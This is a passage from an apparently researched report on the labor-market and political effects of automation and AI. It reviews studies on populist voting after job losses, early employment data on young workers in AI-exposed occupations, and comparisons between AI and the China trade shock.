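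The same researchers then studied automation in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021). They base a person's exposure on the jobs that similar people in the region held before robots arrived. In an invented example, half of the men with vocational training in a region used to work in factories, compared with 5% of women with degrees, and robots can do 80% of factory work and 10% of other work. The men's exposure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the women's is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. The researchers multiply each score by the pace at which the country was installing robots. A 22-year-old who would once have got a factory job but never did still counts as exposed. A similar measure for AI could include graduates whom employers never hire.

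People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary from the researchers' university, Bocconi. That gap is large because average support was only about 5%. Some of it could have other causes, since men without degrees score high on the exposure measure and may favor the radical right for many other reasons. But the link remained after Anelli and colleagues adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and traditional values.

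Left-wing parties, which usually promise more help for people who lose their jobs, gained nothing. In *We Were The Robots*, an earlier version of the paper, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) suggest that voters no longer believed those promises, partly because governments had less money after the financial crisis. Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that the decline of labor unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, may also have contributed. The 2019 paper also cites an experiment in which people deciding on layoffs chose to dismiss more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Immigrants did not cause the automation, so voters' anger about lost jobs may not be aimed at what caused the losses.

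### Unemployment and trust

Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, used survey answers from 184 regions in 24 European countries between 2000 and 2014. They compared each region with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as a long history of corruption, and adjusted for trends in each part of Europe. When a region's unemployment rate rose by 5 percentage points, trust in politicians and the national parliament fell by about 1.5 points, which is fairly small compared with political trust's standard deviation of 11 points. Satisfaction with democracy fell by about 2.7 points.

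Trust in the police did not fall, and trust in other people fell little if at all. People seem to have lost trust in politicians more than in the state as a whole or in one another.

The effect on votes was larger. Algan and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment caused by the 2008 crash raised the vote for anti-establishment parties, which include the far left and the far right, by 2 to 4 percentage points. They isolated the crash's effect on unemployment by using the size of each region's building industry before 2008, since regions where it was big lost more jobs when the housing boom ended. A simpler comparison of the years before and after the crisis gave 1.3 to 2.4 points.

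Support for these parties depended on how much unemployment had risen rather than on its level. A region where unemployment had jumped from 5% to 10% was more likely to turn to them than one where it had been 15% for decades. The speed of displacement by AI therefore matters, but a forecast that relied on the unemployment rate would miss the votes of displaced workers who have stopped looking for a job.

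### Welfare cuts and the Brexit vote

In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 52% of British voters chose Leave. Algan and colleagues found that the Leave share was 4 to 5.5 percentage points higher for each point by which a district's unemployment rate had risen after the crisis. When they used the building industry to isolate the effect of unemployment, the estimate rose to 12 to 17 points. Unemployment had risen by 2 points on average, so the higher estimate would attribute 24 to 34 points of the Leave vote to that rise. An effect that large is hard to believe, which suggests that districts with many building workers also differed in other ways.

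Government policy after the crisis may have mattered as much as the crisis itself. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) uses results from every British election since 2000, along with surveys that interview the same people repeatedly. People and places that lost more from the welfare cuts that began in 2010 moved further toward the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, and were more likely to support Leave. In LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), Fetzer attributes 6 to 11 points of the Leave vote to protest against the cuts, and even the lower figure exceeds the margin of victory.

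Critics, including the political scientist Robert Ford, have pointed out that many Leave supporters approved of austerity, but people can favor spending cuts in general and still be angry when they lose their own benefits. The overlap between the estimates for unemployment and for welfare cuts is a bigger problem for forecasters. Places that lost jobs had more people on benefits, so adding the two effects would count some of the same votes twice.

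Fetzer's result and Margalit's finding on aid both suggest that the political effect of displacement depends on what the government does for people who lose their jobs. Nobody has tested whether generous support would prevent a backlash against AI.

### Whether culture explains more

Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris (2016) argue that populism is mainly a backlash against progressive values such as multiculturalism, and that economic hardship matters less. Considerable evidence supports this. Differences in exposure to Chinese imports explain little of the change in how American counties voted. Between 2000 and 2016, more exposed counties moved toward the Republican presidential candidate by about 1 percentage point more than less exposed ones, but the change in counties' votes had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Radical-right parties have also done well in Switzerland, where unemployment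 is low. Algan and colleagues found that rising unemployment hardly changed what people thought of immigrants' effect on their country's culture, so cultural hostility to immigrants must mostly have other causes.

Algan and colleagues object to Inglehart and Norris treating distrust of institutions as a cause of populism separate from the economy, because distrust rises with unemployment.

Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017) found that less-educated men's sense of their own standing fell between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who felt they had low status were more likely to support the radical right. Men can lose status for economic reasons, as when well-paid factory jobs disappear, or for cultural ones, as when society comes to value degrees more than hard physical work. If job loss affects votes partly by lowering people's status, a study that adjusts for status will underestimate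 the effect of job loss. Fear of losing status may matter too. In research summarized by the British institute IFOW, Zhen Jie Im and colleagues found that in 11 European countries the radical right appealed most to people at risk of moving down.

Most likely, economic shocks make people want a change, and culture affects which change they want. Chinese imports helped conservatives in mostly white counties and liberals elsewhere. Rising unemployment helped the far left in Spain and the far right in Hungary. A forecaster could use job losses to predict that votes will shift, but would need other information to predict the direction.

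### From votes to instability

Germany is the best-known case of economic collapse followed by the end of democracy, but the United States had a depression about as deep and kept its democracy. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke (2013) studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars and found that far-right parties gained more where the slump was deeper and longer. The effect was greatest where democracy was new, where an extremist party already existed and where small parties could easily enter parliament.

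Even within Germany, the link between unemployment and voting is inconsistent. *Climate of Hate* cites earlier research finding that unemployed Germans tended to vote for the Communists as well as the Nazis in 1932. It also cites a study that linked unemployment to extremist votes in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930, when the Nazis first became a major party.

Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) found that political unrest increased and parliaments became more fragmented after financial crises in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. But financial crises also destroy savings and businesses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of job loss. Some of the effects may also fade. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that voting in legislatures becomes more polarized after a financial crisis, but only temporarily.

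Greece and Spain are useful recent cases because unemployment rose above 20% in both. Radical parties grew quickly, and in Greece the radical left governed in coalition with a nationalist party. Both countries continued to hold free elections and change governments peacefully.

Long-term joblessness can also make people withdraw from public life. In Marienthal, for example, researchers found apathy rather than revolt. Multiplying an estimate of displaced workers by an estimate of votes per worker therefore does not give the probability of democratic breakdown. Too few democracies have collapsed after mass job loss to estimate that probability.

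### If the displaced are graduates in cities

Most of this evidence comes from shocks to manufacturing and construction, which employ relatively few graduates. Algan and colleagues found that unemployment reduced political trust more among people without degrees, so the same number of lost jobs might reduce it less if AI displaces graduates.

The political effect of job loss also depends on where displaced workers live. Autor and colleagues think trade had a strong political effect partly because it harmed identifiable workers and places, whereas technology has affected both factory towns and cities with many office jobs. Many American office workers live in heavily Democratic cities, where a few thousand angry voters would seldom change which party wins but could change which Democrat does, much as moderate Democrats lost ground to liberal ones in trade-exposed counties with non-white majorities.

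Graduates vote and donate more than other people and are more likely to know how to run a campaign. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2012) argued that the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010, was more likely in countries where schooling had expanded but good jobs had not. Those countries were mostly autocracies, where people could not vote the government out, so the parallel with the United States or Europe is weak.

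Learning that automation threatens jobs may not change people's politics. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Workers who have actually been laid off may respond differently.

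To show that AI job losses affected the November 2026 US midterms, a researcher would have to compare how votes changed in districts that lost more jobs to AI and districts that lost fewer. Campaign speeches about AI and jobs are evidence only of what candidates think will win votes. Measures of AI exposure are a poor substitute for actual job losses, because they would mostly pick out educated cities, which differ from other places in many ways. A finding of no effect in 2026 would not rule out a later one, since the import surge that followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 did not visibly change which party won seats until 2010.

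Chinese officials have started to worry about job losses from AI before any large losses have occurred. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports asking roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second, almost level with misinformation, in early 2026. The sample is tiny, but official documents changed in the same direction. A government framework from September 2025 warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", and the five-year plan of March 2026 promised to address AI's impact on employment.

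Sheehan traces the change partly to Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu was introducing driverless taxis in 2024. A taxi company's public letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods spread widely online. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralyzed the service by booking rides and canceling them, but could find no record of it. Several policy specialists independently said that the outcry had made officials take job losses seriously.

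Chinese state media now tell people not to panic, and an arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company can't legally dismiss someone just because AI can do the job. Such a rule could slow displacement, but employers might respond by hiring fewer young people, who already have trouble finding work.

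## What employment data show about AI so far

Researchers have looked for effects of AI on employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Few know which employers use AI, and hardly any follow the people who lost a job or never got one.

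### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched figures come from the payroll company ADP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) covers 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the difference is modest: employment has grown 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7% of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total.

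*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll data through June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. If their employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the rest, every 100 jobs would have become 110. There were 89, a shortfall of 19%, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

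The shortfall comes from less hiring, not more layoffs. Young workers left or lost jobs exposed to AI less often than before, and base pay hardly diverged. Employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, not in those where they mainly use it as an assistant.

The 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

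### Household surveys, Denmark and firms that adopt AI

Yale's Budget Lab used the CPS and found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. A follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations found the same. Both findings are compatible with the ADP results, which also show little effect when all ages are combined. The CPS sample is too small to give precise figures for 23-year-olds in particular occupations.

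The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the view that AI caused the fall. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but no link between changes at a firm and whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the fall should be steeper where people use it more. (Firms might also cut hiring because they expect AI to improve, whether or not their staff use it yet.)

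Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings to compare US firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. Adopters also dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to manage with fewer junior workers may have been the most eager to adopt it. Another study found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

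About 95% of firms using AI said their total employment had stayed the same, according to a business survey cited in *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili's (2026) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

### Interest rates, remote work and earlier trends

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

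| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for rates makes almost no difference, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction work, mostly have low AI exposure. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the harm from higher rates to office jobs. Using government records, Lee Tucker found a 12.4% relative decline among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

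Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as ADP data allowed and still found a link with AI exposure. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

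Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the last two estimates in the table are not statistically significant at the 5% level. It is unclear whether this adjustment is right. If AI is best at what schools and universities teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. If the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

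Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by late 2022. The other 17 or so took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal doesn't explain them.

Still, such relative declines among young workers can happen without AI. Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports similar ones around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of young graduates' trouble to a low hiring rate across the economy, which hurts people without a job more than people who have one.

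None of these other explanations accounts for the whole decline, and interest rates account for little of it. AI is probably part of the cause, but its share could be small, given the Danish results and the education adjustment.

### How much job loss a finding of "no effect" allows

A study can find no clear effect either because there was none or because the data are too imprecise to show it. Meng and Chen calculated how much job loss the household surveys actually rule out. Their benchmark is a world in which employers turned all the time that AI saves into lower employment. The main calculation re-estimates the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations:

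1. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3% more in the more exposed occupations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0% less to 7.6% more, so the data can't exclude a relative fall of 5.0%.
2. The surveys don't record AI use in each occupation, so Meng and Chen assume that it is proportional to exposure. Workers in the more exposed group then do roughly 13 percentage points more of their work with AI.
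3. Dividing 5.0 by 13 gives about 0.39. Each extra percentage point of work done with AI could have lowered employment by up to 0.39%.
4. In other surveys, workers report how many hours they use AI and how much time it saves them. An hour of use saves about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. If employers converted all of that into lower employment, each percentage point of work done with AI would lower employment by 0.36%.

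Because the bound of 0.39 is larger than the benchmark of 0.36, the data can't rule out that every hour saved was an hour of employment lost. They are also consistent with no loss, and the central estimate points slightly toward gains in exposed occupations. A second comparison, modeled on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, gives a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

By mid-2026, American workers reported that AI was saving them about 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had converted all of that time into job cuts, more than 3 million jobs would have been lost, though fewer people would be out of work because many would have moved to other occupations. A statement that AI has had "no detectable effect" on employment therefore does not rule out a large effect.

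The bound of 0.39 is only slightly above the benchmark of 0.36. If AI use rises with exposure just over 10% more steeply than Meng and Chen assume, the bound falls below the benchmark and the data exclude full conversion. The calculation also assumes that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen don't put the ADP figures for young workers on this scale because they can't match the occupations and weights used in those figures.

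The Danish data are consistent only with smaller job losses. Meng and Chen estimate that workplaces that encouraged AI saved about 1% more working time than others. Job losses among young workers could equal at most about a third of that saving, assuming that the additional users save as much time as existing ones and that older workers' employment did not change.

### Fewer office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that total employment has also been falling since late 2022 in the main white-collar industries: information, finance and insurance, and professional and business services. These industries had added jobs steadily in the 2010s, and their output has kept rising. The institute, a labor-market research group, says companies have been correcting for excessive hiring during the pandemic, streamlining operations and automating more work,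 partly with AI.

The timing of the decline doesn't show how much of it is due to AI. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, according to a chart in Palagashvili's testimony. But a correction in the technology industry can't explain most of the gap among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap barely changed when they left out computer occupations and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

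Some kinds of office work have shrunk much faster than others. Employment in the information sector has fallen 8.5% since 2023, though the Economic Policy Institute stresses that the sector is a very small part of the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and customer service workers, while it has grown among young home health aides, whose work is little exposed to AI.

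### Whether people stay in the labor force

Payroll records can't show what happens to people who don't get hired. A 23-year-old missing from ADP's data may be working for a small firm, studying, looking for a job or no longer looking.

Some may be working for themselves. Palagashvili found that the number of self-employed people without employees rose 20% in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–2023 and 2025, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. The CPS counts these people as employed, so they don't lower participation. But the figures cover all ages and can't show whether people chose to work for themselves or couldn't find a job.

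Most of the evidence on young people suggests that they are still looking for work. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens found that the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than 2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. According to CIO Dive, the fall appeared mainly as higher unemployment, not as people leaving the labor force. *Frozen job ladder*, from the Canadian bank RBC, reports stable participation among recent college graduates and falling enrollment in graduate school, which suggests that graduates aren't staying in school until the job market improves.

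None of this separates young people by AI exposure, which is difficult because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job. The Dallas Fed article *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco) gives the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer. If that graduate were unemployed and had last worked in a café, for instance, the survey would count them as an unemployed café worker, in an occupation with little AI exposure.

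Atkinson and Yamco instead looked at people's moves into work. They found no rise in layoffs among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and no unusual fall in hiring of the unemployed. But fewer young people were moving directly from outside the labor force into exposed jobs, as students do when they have an offer before graduating. Those who don't find a job right away may start searching and become unemployed, or may stay out of the labor force.

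Comparing young graduates' unemployment with that of other young people can also mislead. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* finds that the graduates' advantage has narrowed for two decades, and that most of the narrowing happened before generative AI. One likely reason is that labor-force participation has fallen among young people without degrees.

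*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) comes closest to showing how long workers of all ages search for jobs. It groups CPS respondents by the share of their occupation's tasks that AI could speed up. In the top group, where the share is at least 75%, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points between late 2022 and spring 2026, compared with 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups. The top group is only 4% of the labor force, but it includes programmers, bookkeepers and insurance claims clerks like Dana.

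The rise occurred mainly because unemployed people in this group became less likely to find a job in any given month. Since 2012, an average of about 24% of them had found one each month, which implies a typical search of about four months. At a hypothetical rate of 20%, the search would take five months. The job-finding rate for highly exposed workers in industries that use a lot of AI recovered somewhat in early 2026.

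Ahn and Carollo also estimated exits from the labor force. People whose occupations are more exposed to AI are generally less likely to leave it, whether they have a job or are unemployed. But most people outside the labor force don't report an occupation, so Ahn and Carollo had to fill in many occupations from earlier interviews or from people with similar characteristics. These estimates are too rough to detect a small rise in exits.

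Older workers are the group most likely to leave the labor force after losing a job. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, compares CPS interviews with the same people a year apart. Before ChatGPT, workers aged 55 and over in jobs exposed to AI were less likely than others to stop working, but most of that advantage has since disappeared. In the paper's model, the predicted chance of being out of work a year later rises from 8.7% to 11.1% for computer programmers, but only from 13.5% to 13.7% for painters.

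The increase is in unemployment, with no clear rise in exits from the labor force. That is mildly reassuring, but the second interview comes only a year after the first, so someone who lost a job between the two may have been looking for just a few months. In the Displaced Worker Survey, which covers job losses over the previous three years, more than a quarter of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were outside the labor force in January 2024. Some of the older programmers and accountants whom the CPS now counts as unemployed may also leave the labor force later.

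## Whether workers and places hit by AI resemble those hit before

Employment data can't yet show what becomes of people who lose their jobs to AI, so forecasters borrow from earlier shocks. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI is "following the same playbook" as Chinese imports. Such a comparison rests on four premises:

1. Workers exposed to AI resemble the workers whom earlier shocks displaced.
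2. They live in similar places.
3. Employers respond to AI much as they responded to imports or robots.
4. Displaced workers have similar chances of finding other work.

If all four are true, people displaced by AI should leave the labor force about as often as displaced factory workers did, and the hardest-hit places should take about as long to recover. If one is false, the outcome could be better or worse, depending on how the two cases differ.

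### Workers with more schooling and higher pay

*AI versus the China Shock*, a June 2026 paper from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, compares the workers most exposed to each shock. It sorts workers by how much Chinese imports grew in their industry between 1991 and 2007, relative to the industry's output. For 82% of American workers, including everyone outside manufacturing, there was no growth. Another 14% worked in industries where imports rose by less than 15 percentage points. The other 5% (the shares are rounded) worked in industries with larger increases, such as toys and sporting goods (70 points) and footwear (77 points). This last group numbered about 6 million and included roughly a third of all manufacturing workers.

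The think tank measured an occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could help a worker finish in half the time or less, with extra software if necessary. Nobody knows how high that share must be before a job is at risk, so the comparison uses several cutoffs. The table shows the broadest and narrowest AI groups.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Broadest AI group | Narrowest AI group |
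|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 5% | 27% | Under 1% |
| Cutoff | Imports up by at least 15 points | At least half of tasks | At least 90% of tasks |
| High school or less | A majority | 17% | A third as many as have an advanced degree |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% | Three times as many as have high school or less |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% | Nearly two-thirds |

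Workers exposed to imports were 10.4 percentage points more likely than other workers of their time to have no schooling beyond high school, while the AI groups are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely than today's workforce. Americans have become more educated since the early 1990s, which explains only part of the difference in education between the two groups.

So the typical worker exposed to AI does not resemble the typical worker exposed to imports. But the two kinds of exposure carry different risks. The 5% turned out to be in serious danger of losing their jobs, whereas someone who can finish half their tasks twice as fast may simply do more work.

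### Why well-paid workers recovered from Chinese imports

The difference in pay matters because well-paid workers had almost no lasting loss of earnings from the China shock. In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 people with steady work histories from 1992 to 2007. They divided these people into thirds by their earlier pay relative to others of the same age, and estimated how much more a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of import exposure lost than one at the 25th. The table converts their estimates of the total loss over 16 years into percentages of one year's starting pay.

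| Pay before the shock | At the first employer | At other manufacturers | In other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −59% | +6% | −69% | −122% |
| Middle third | −57% | +18% | −28% | −67% |
| Highest third | −61% | +15% | +45% | −1% |

Workers in all three pay groups lost about the same amount at their first employer. The best-paid third made up for it, mostly by moving to industries that Chinese imports didn't threaten. The lowest-paid third often moved to another manufacturer, where imports hit them again. The individual figures are imprecise, and the total for the best-paid third could plausibly be anything from a loss of 29% of a year's pay to a gain of 26%.

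Few of these workers stopped working for whole years. The number of years with any earnings hardly changed in any of the three groups, and higher exposure raised the chance of ever receiving SSDI by only 0.6 percentage points. But a person who worked in January and then left the labor force still counts as having worked that year. The 2013 study of places by Autor, Dorn and Hanson used surveys about a single week and found more people leaving the labor force. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, participation fell by 0.83 percentage points among people without a college education and 0.30 points among those with one. Education therefore seems to have prevented many exits, but not all.

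High pay has given much less protection in mass layoffs. Studies that follow only people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs generally find that high and low earners suffer about equally. In the trade study, well-paid workers more often left before the mass layoff, and many of them presumably chose to. This suggests that they did well because they had other jobs to go to and time to move. If a company replaces a whole department with AI in a month, its best-paid staff will not have that time.

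### Places that differ less from one another

Exposure to AI is spread much more evenly across the country than exposure to Chinese imports was. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, the next 40 had 3.2 times, and the next 50 had 2.1 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. They also have unusually many graduates, as did the places that recovered best from the China shock.

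The way the two exposures are measured explains some of this contrast. If 27% of workers in the average place are exposed to AI, no place can have more than 3.7 times the average, because every worker there would then be exposed. But 1.2 times is far below that limit, so the even spread is mostly real. Actual job losses could still be more concentrated than exposure, for example if AI replaced programmers and few other workers.

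A research center at Tufts University's Fletcher School seems to conclude the opposite. *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* projects that AI could displace about 9.3 million US workers within two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, not counting any new jobs. It names San Jose as the metropolitan area at greatest risk and puts university towns such as Durham, Boulder and Ann Arbor in the top 25. The center's chair, Bhaskar Chakravorti, calls such places a "wired belt" and, according to Fortune (2026), expects most of the losses in a handful of metropolitan areas.

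The Tufts figures support the view that AI's effects will be dispersed. They put 9.9% of jobs at risk in San Jose, the worst-hit area, which is less than twice the average of roughly 6% across industries. In the ten areas most exposed to imports, exposure averaged nearly six times the overall average. Large cities will probably lose the most jobs in total, but they have the most jobs of nearly every kind.

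An even spread makes it less likely that a whole town will collapse, as Autor argued from the decline of clerical work.

### Employers that gain from the change

Autor has compared the two shocks in several interviews. He thinks their main similarity is that both can change some kinds of work very quickly. But AI's effects should be less tied to particular places and should fall on occupations rather than whole industries, and many employers should benefit.

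Chinese competition pushed prices below what many American manufacturers could afford to charge, and some closed. AI instead lets a business produce the same output with fewer inputs. Gardels, in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, quotes Autor as expecting no "existential elimination" of industries. A translation agency may be an exception if its clients can use machine translation, because it then faces much the same price competition as furniture makers did.

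An employer that gains from AI may expand and hire. In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, Papanikolaou (2025) reports from research with colleagues that companies that adopted AI had higher sales and profits, and that their total employment rose. Demand for an occupation fell when AI could do a little of everything in it, but fell much less when AI could do only a few of its tasks, because people then spent more time on the rest. For example, software that files expense reports gives an economist more time for economics, whereas telephone operators had little else to do once switching became automatic.

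A company's current staff may not benefit from its growth. In their patent research, Kogan and Papanikolaou linked even technology that assists labor to losses for workers already in an occupation, but found that people entering it earned more. The losses fell mainly on white-collar workers whose skills had become dated. Papanikolaou adds that more than half of the average loss came from people who changed employers and took a large pay cut at the same time.

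The American figures on abolished positions and the Norwegian figures on disability claims suggest that losing a job at a thriving company may be worse for the worker than losing one in a closure.

### When the occupation itself loses value

Autor argues that harm spreads more widely when it hits occupations rather than industries, but such harm may also be harder to escape. In the 2000s, an accountant at a failing furniture maker could take an accounting job at a hospital. If AI reduces the need for accountants, the hospital won't be hiring them either. Many well-paid workers in the trade study probably recovered by changing industries but not occupations, though the study's Social Security records don't list occupations. A forecaster who applies these workers' near-zero loss to AI assumes that displaced workers can still do this.

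In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Autor says that people are paid for expertise, meaning a skill that is both useful and scarce. Taxi drivers once earned more because they knew the streets, until phones gave everyone the same knowledge. A translator who loses work to a machine can probably find another job, but seldom one that pays as well, because jobs that people can start without training pay little. An average may hide such losses. Autor says that "no one experiences 5%" if AI makes the labor market 5% better overall, since some people could be far worse off and others far better off.

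Workers displaced by AI seem likely to lose status, as earlier displaced workers did. A lawyer or programmer may have built an identity around a hard-won skill, much as a machinist did. Research on whether education reduces the distress of losing a job is mixed. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite one study in which educated people were less distressed after a job loss because they expected to find other work, and another in which education protected people from depression but a prestigious occupation made them more vulnerable to it.

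### Whether a degree will still protect people

The Economic Innovation Group concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that "weathered the China Shock just fine". The best objection to taking reassurance from this is that education protected workers while employers' demand for it was rising. Autor told Mounk that from the 1980s to 2020, computers were very good for educated adults and, on average, bad for people without degrees. Computers could only follow written rules, so they took over routine work and left judgment to professionals. AI learns from examples and can do some tasks for which nobody could write the rules, including some that professionals do.

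Adam Ozimek, who co-wrote the comparison, answered this objection in the Economic Innovation Group's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026). Since 1940, the most educated third of American workers has almost always had lower unemployment than the least educated third. Ozimek's explanation is that more educated workers have more jobs to fall back on. A person at the top of the job ladder can take a slightly worse job, and then a worse one still, while a person at the bottom can only become unemployed.

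The ladder argument is a good reason to expect fewer graduates to leave the labor force, even if demand for graduates falls. But it also implies that they will often take lower pay. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree took a 20% wage cut, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, although a Swedish study found smaller losses among the more educated. If Wu is right that men without degrees quit when their pay falls too far behind that of their peers, some displaced graduates may also refuse lower-paid jobs. Those who accept them will compete with people who have fewer alternatives.

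Technology that replaces labor has harmed graduates before. Papanikolaou reports that between 1980 and 2010 such technology lowered earnings in both manual and office jobs, and among people with and without degrees.

### If too many people need a new job at once

Ozimek's ladder also depends on employers hiring for the lower-rung jobs. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) report describes the view that AI will replace human intellect in many fields at once and cause mass unemployment. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and doubts that new jobs would fully replace them.

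An even spread of job losses across the country would be much less reassuring if AI eliminated far more jobs than imports did. Suppose that imports eliminate 1% of the country's jobs and AI eliminates 5% (invented numbers). The places hit hardest by imports, at 5.8 times the national average, lose 5.8% of their jobs, while most other places lose very few. The places hit hardest by AI, at 1.2 times the average, lose 6%, but the average place loses 5%. The worst local losses are nearly the same, but workers displaced by AI have hardly any better places to move to.

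The jobs AI can't do may also be poor substitutes for the ones it can. The Fletcher School counts 38% of American workers as safe from AI, but this group includes roofers, orderlies and dishwashers and is among the lowest paid. Manning and Aguirre point out that if many displaced clerks moved into child care, they would change the prospects of people already working there.

The Economic Innovation Group considers such a large shock unlikely, partly because AI on that scale would need data centers that take years to build. It also argues that governments could do more about a national shock than a local one, since the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates for the whole country but not for Hickory alone, and that rapid growth from AI would create other jobs. This is a reasonable answer to a general shortage of jobs, but it doesn't help much with workers whose expertise has lost its value,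 because lower interest rates can't make a skill scarce again. The group also accepts that comparisons with the China shock would be pointless if AI upended the labor market overnight, so its reassurance applies to a moderate shock.

### People who never had the job

These comparisons describe people who already work in exposed occupations, but the ADP data show a shortfall in hiring young workers rather than widespread layoffs. A new 22-year-old graduate has the education that the Economic Innovation Group counts as protection, but has no savings, experience or employer.

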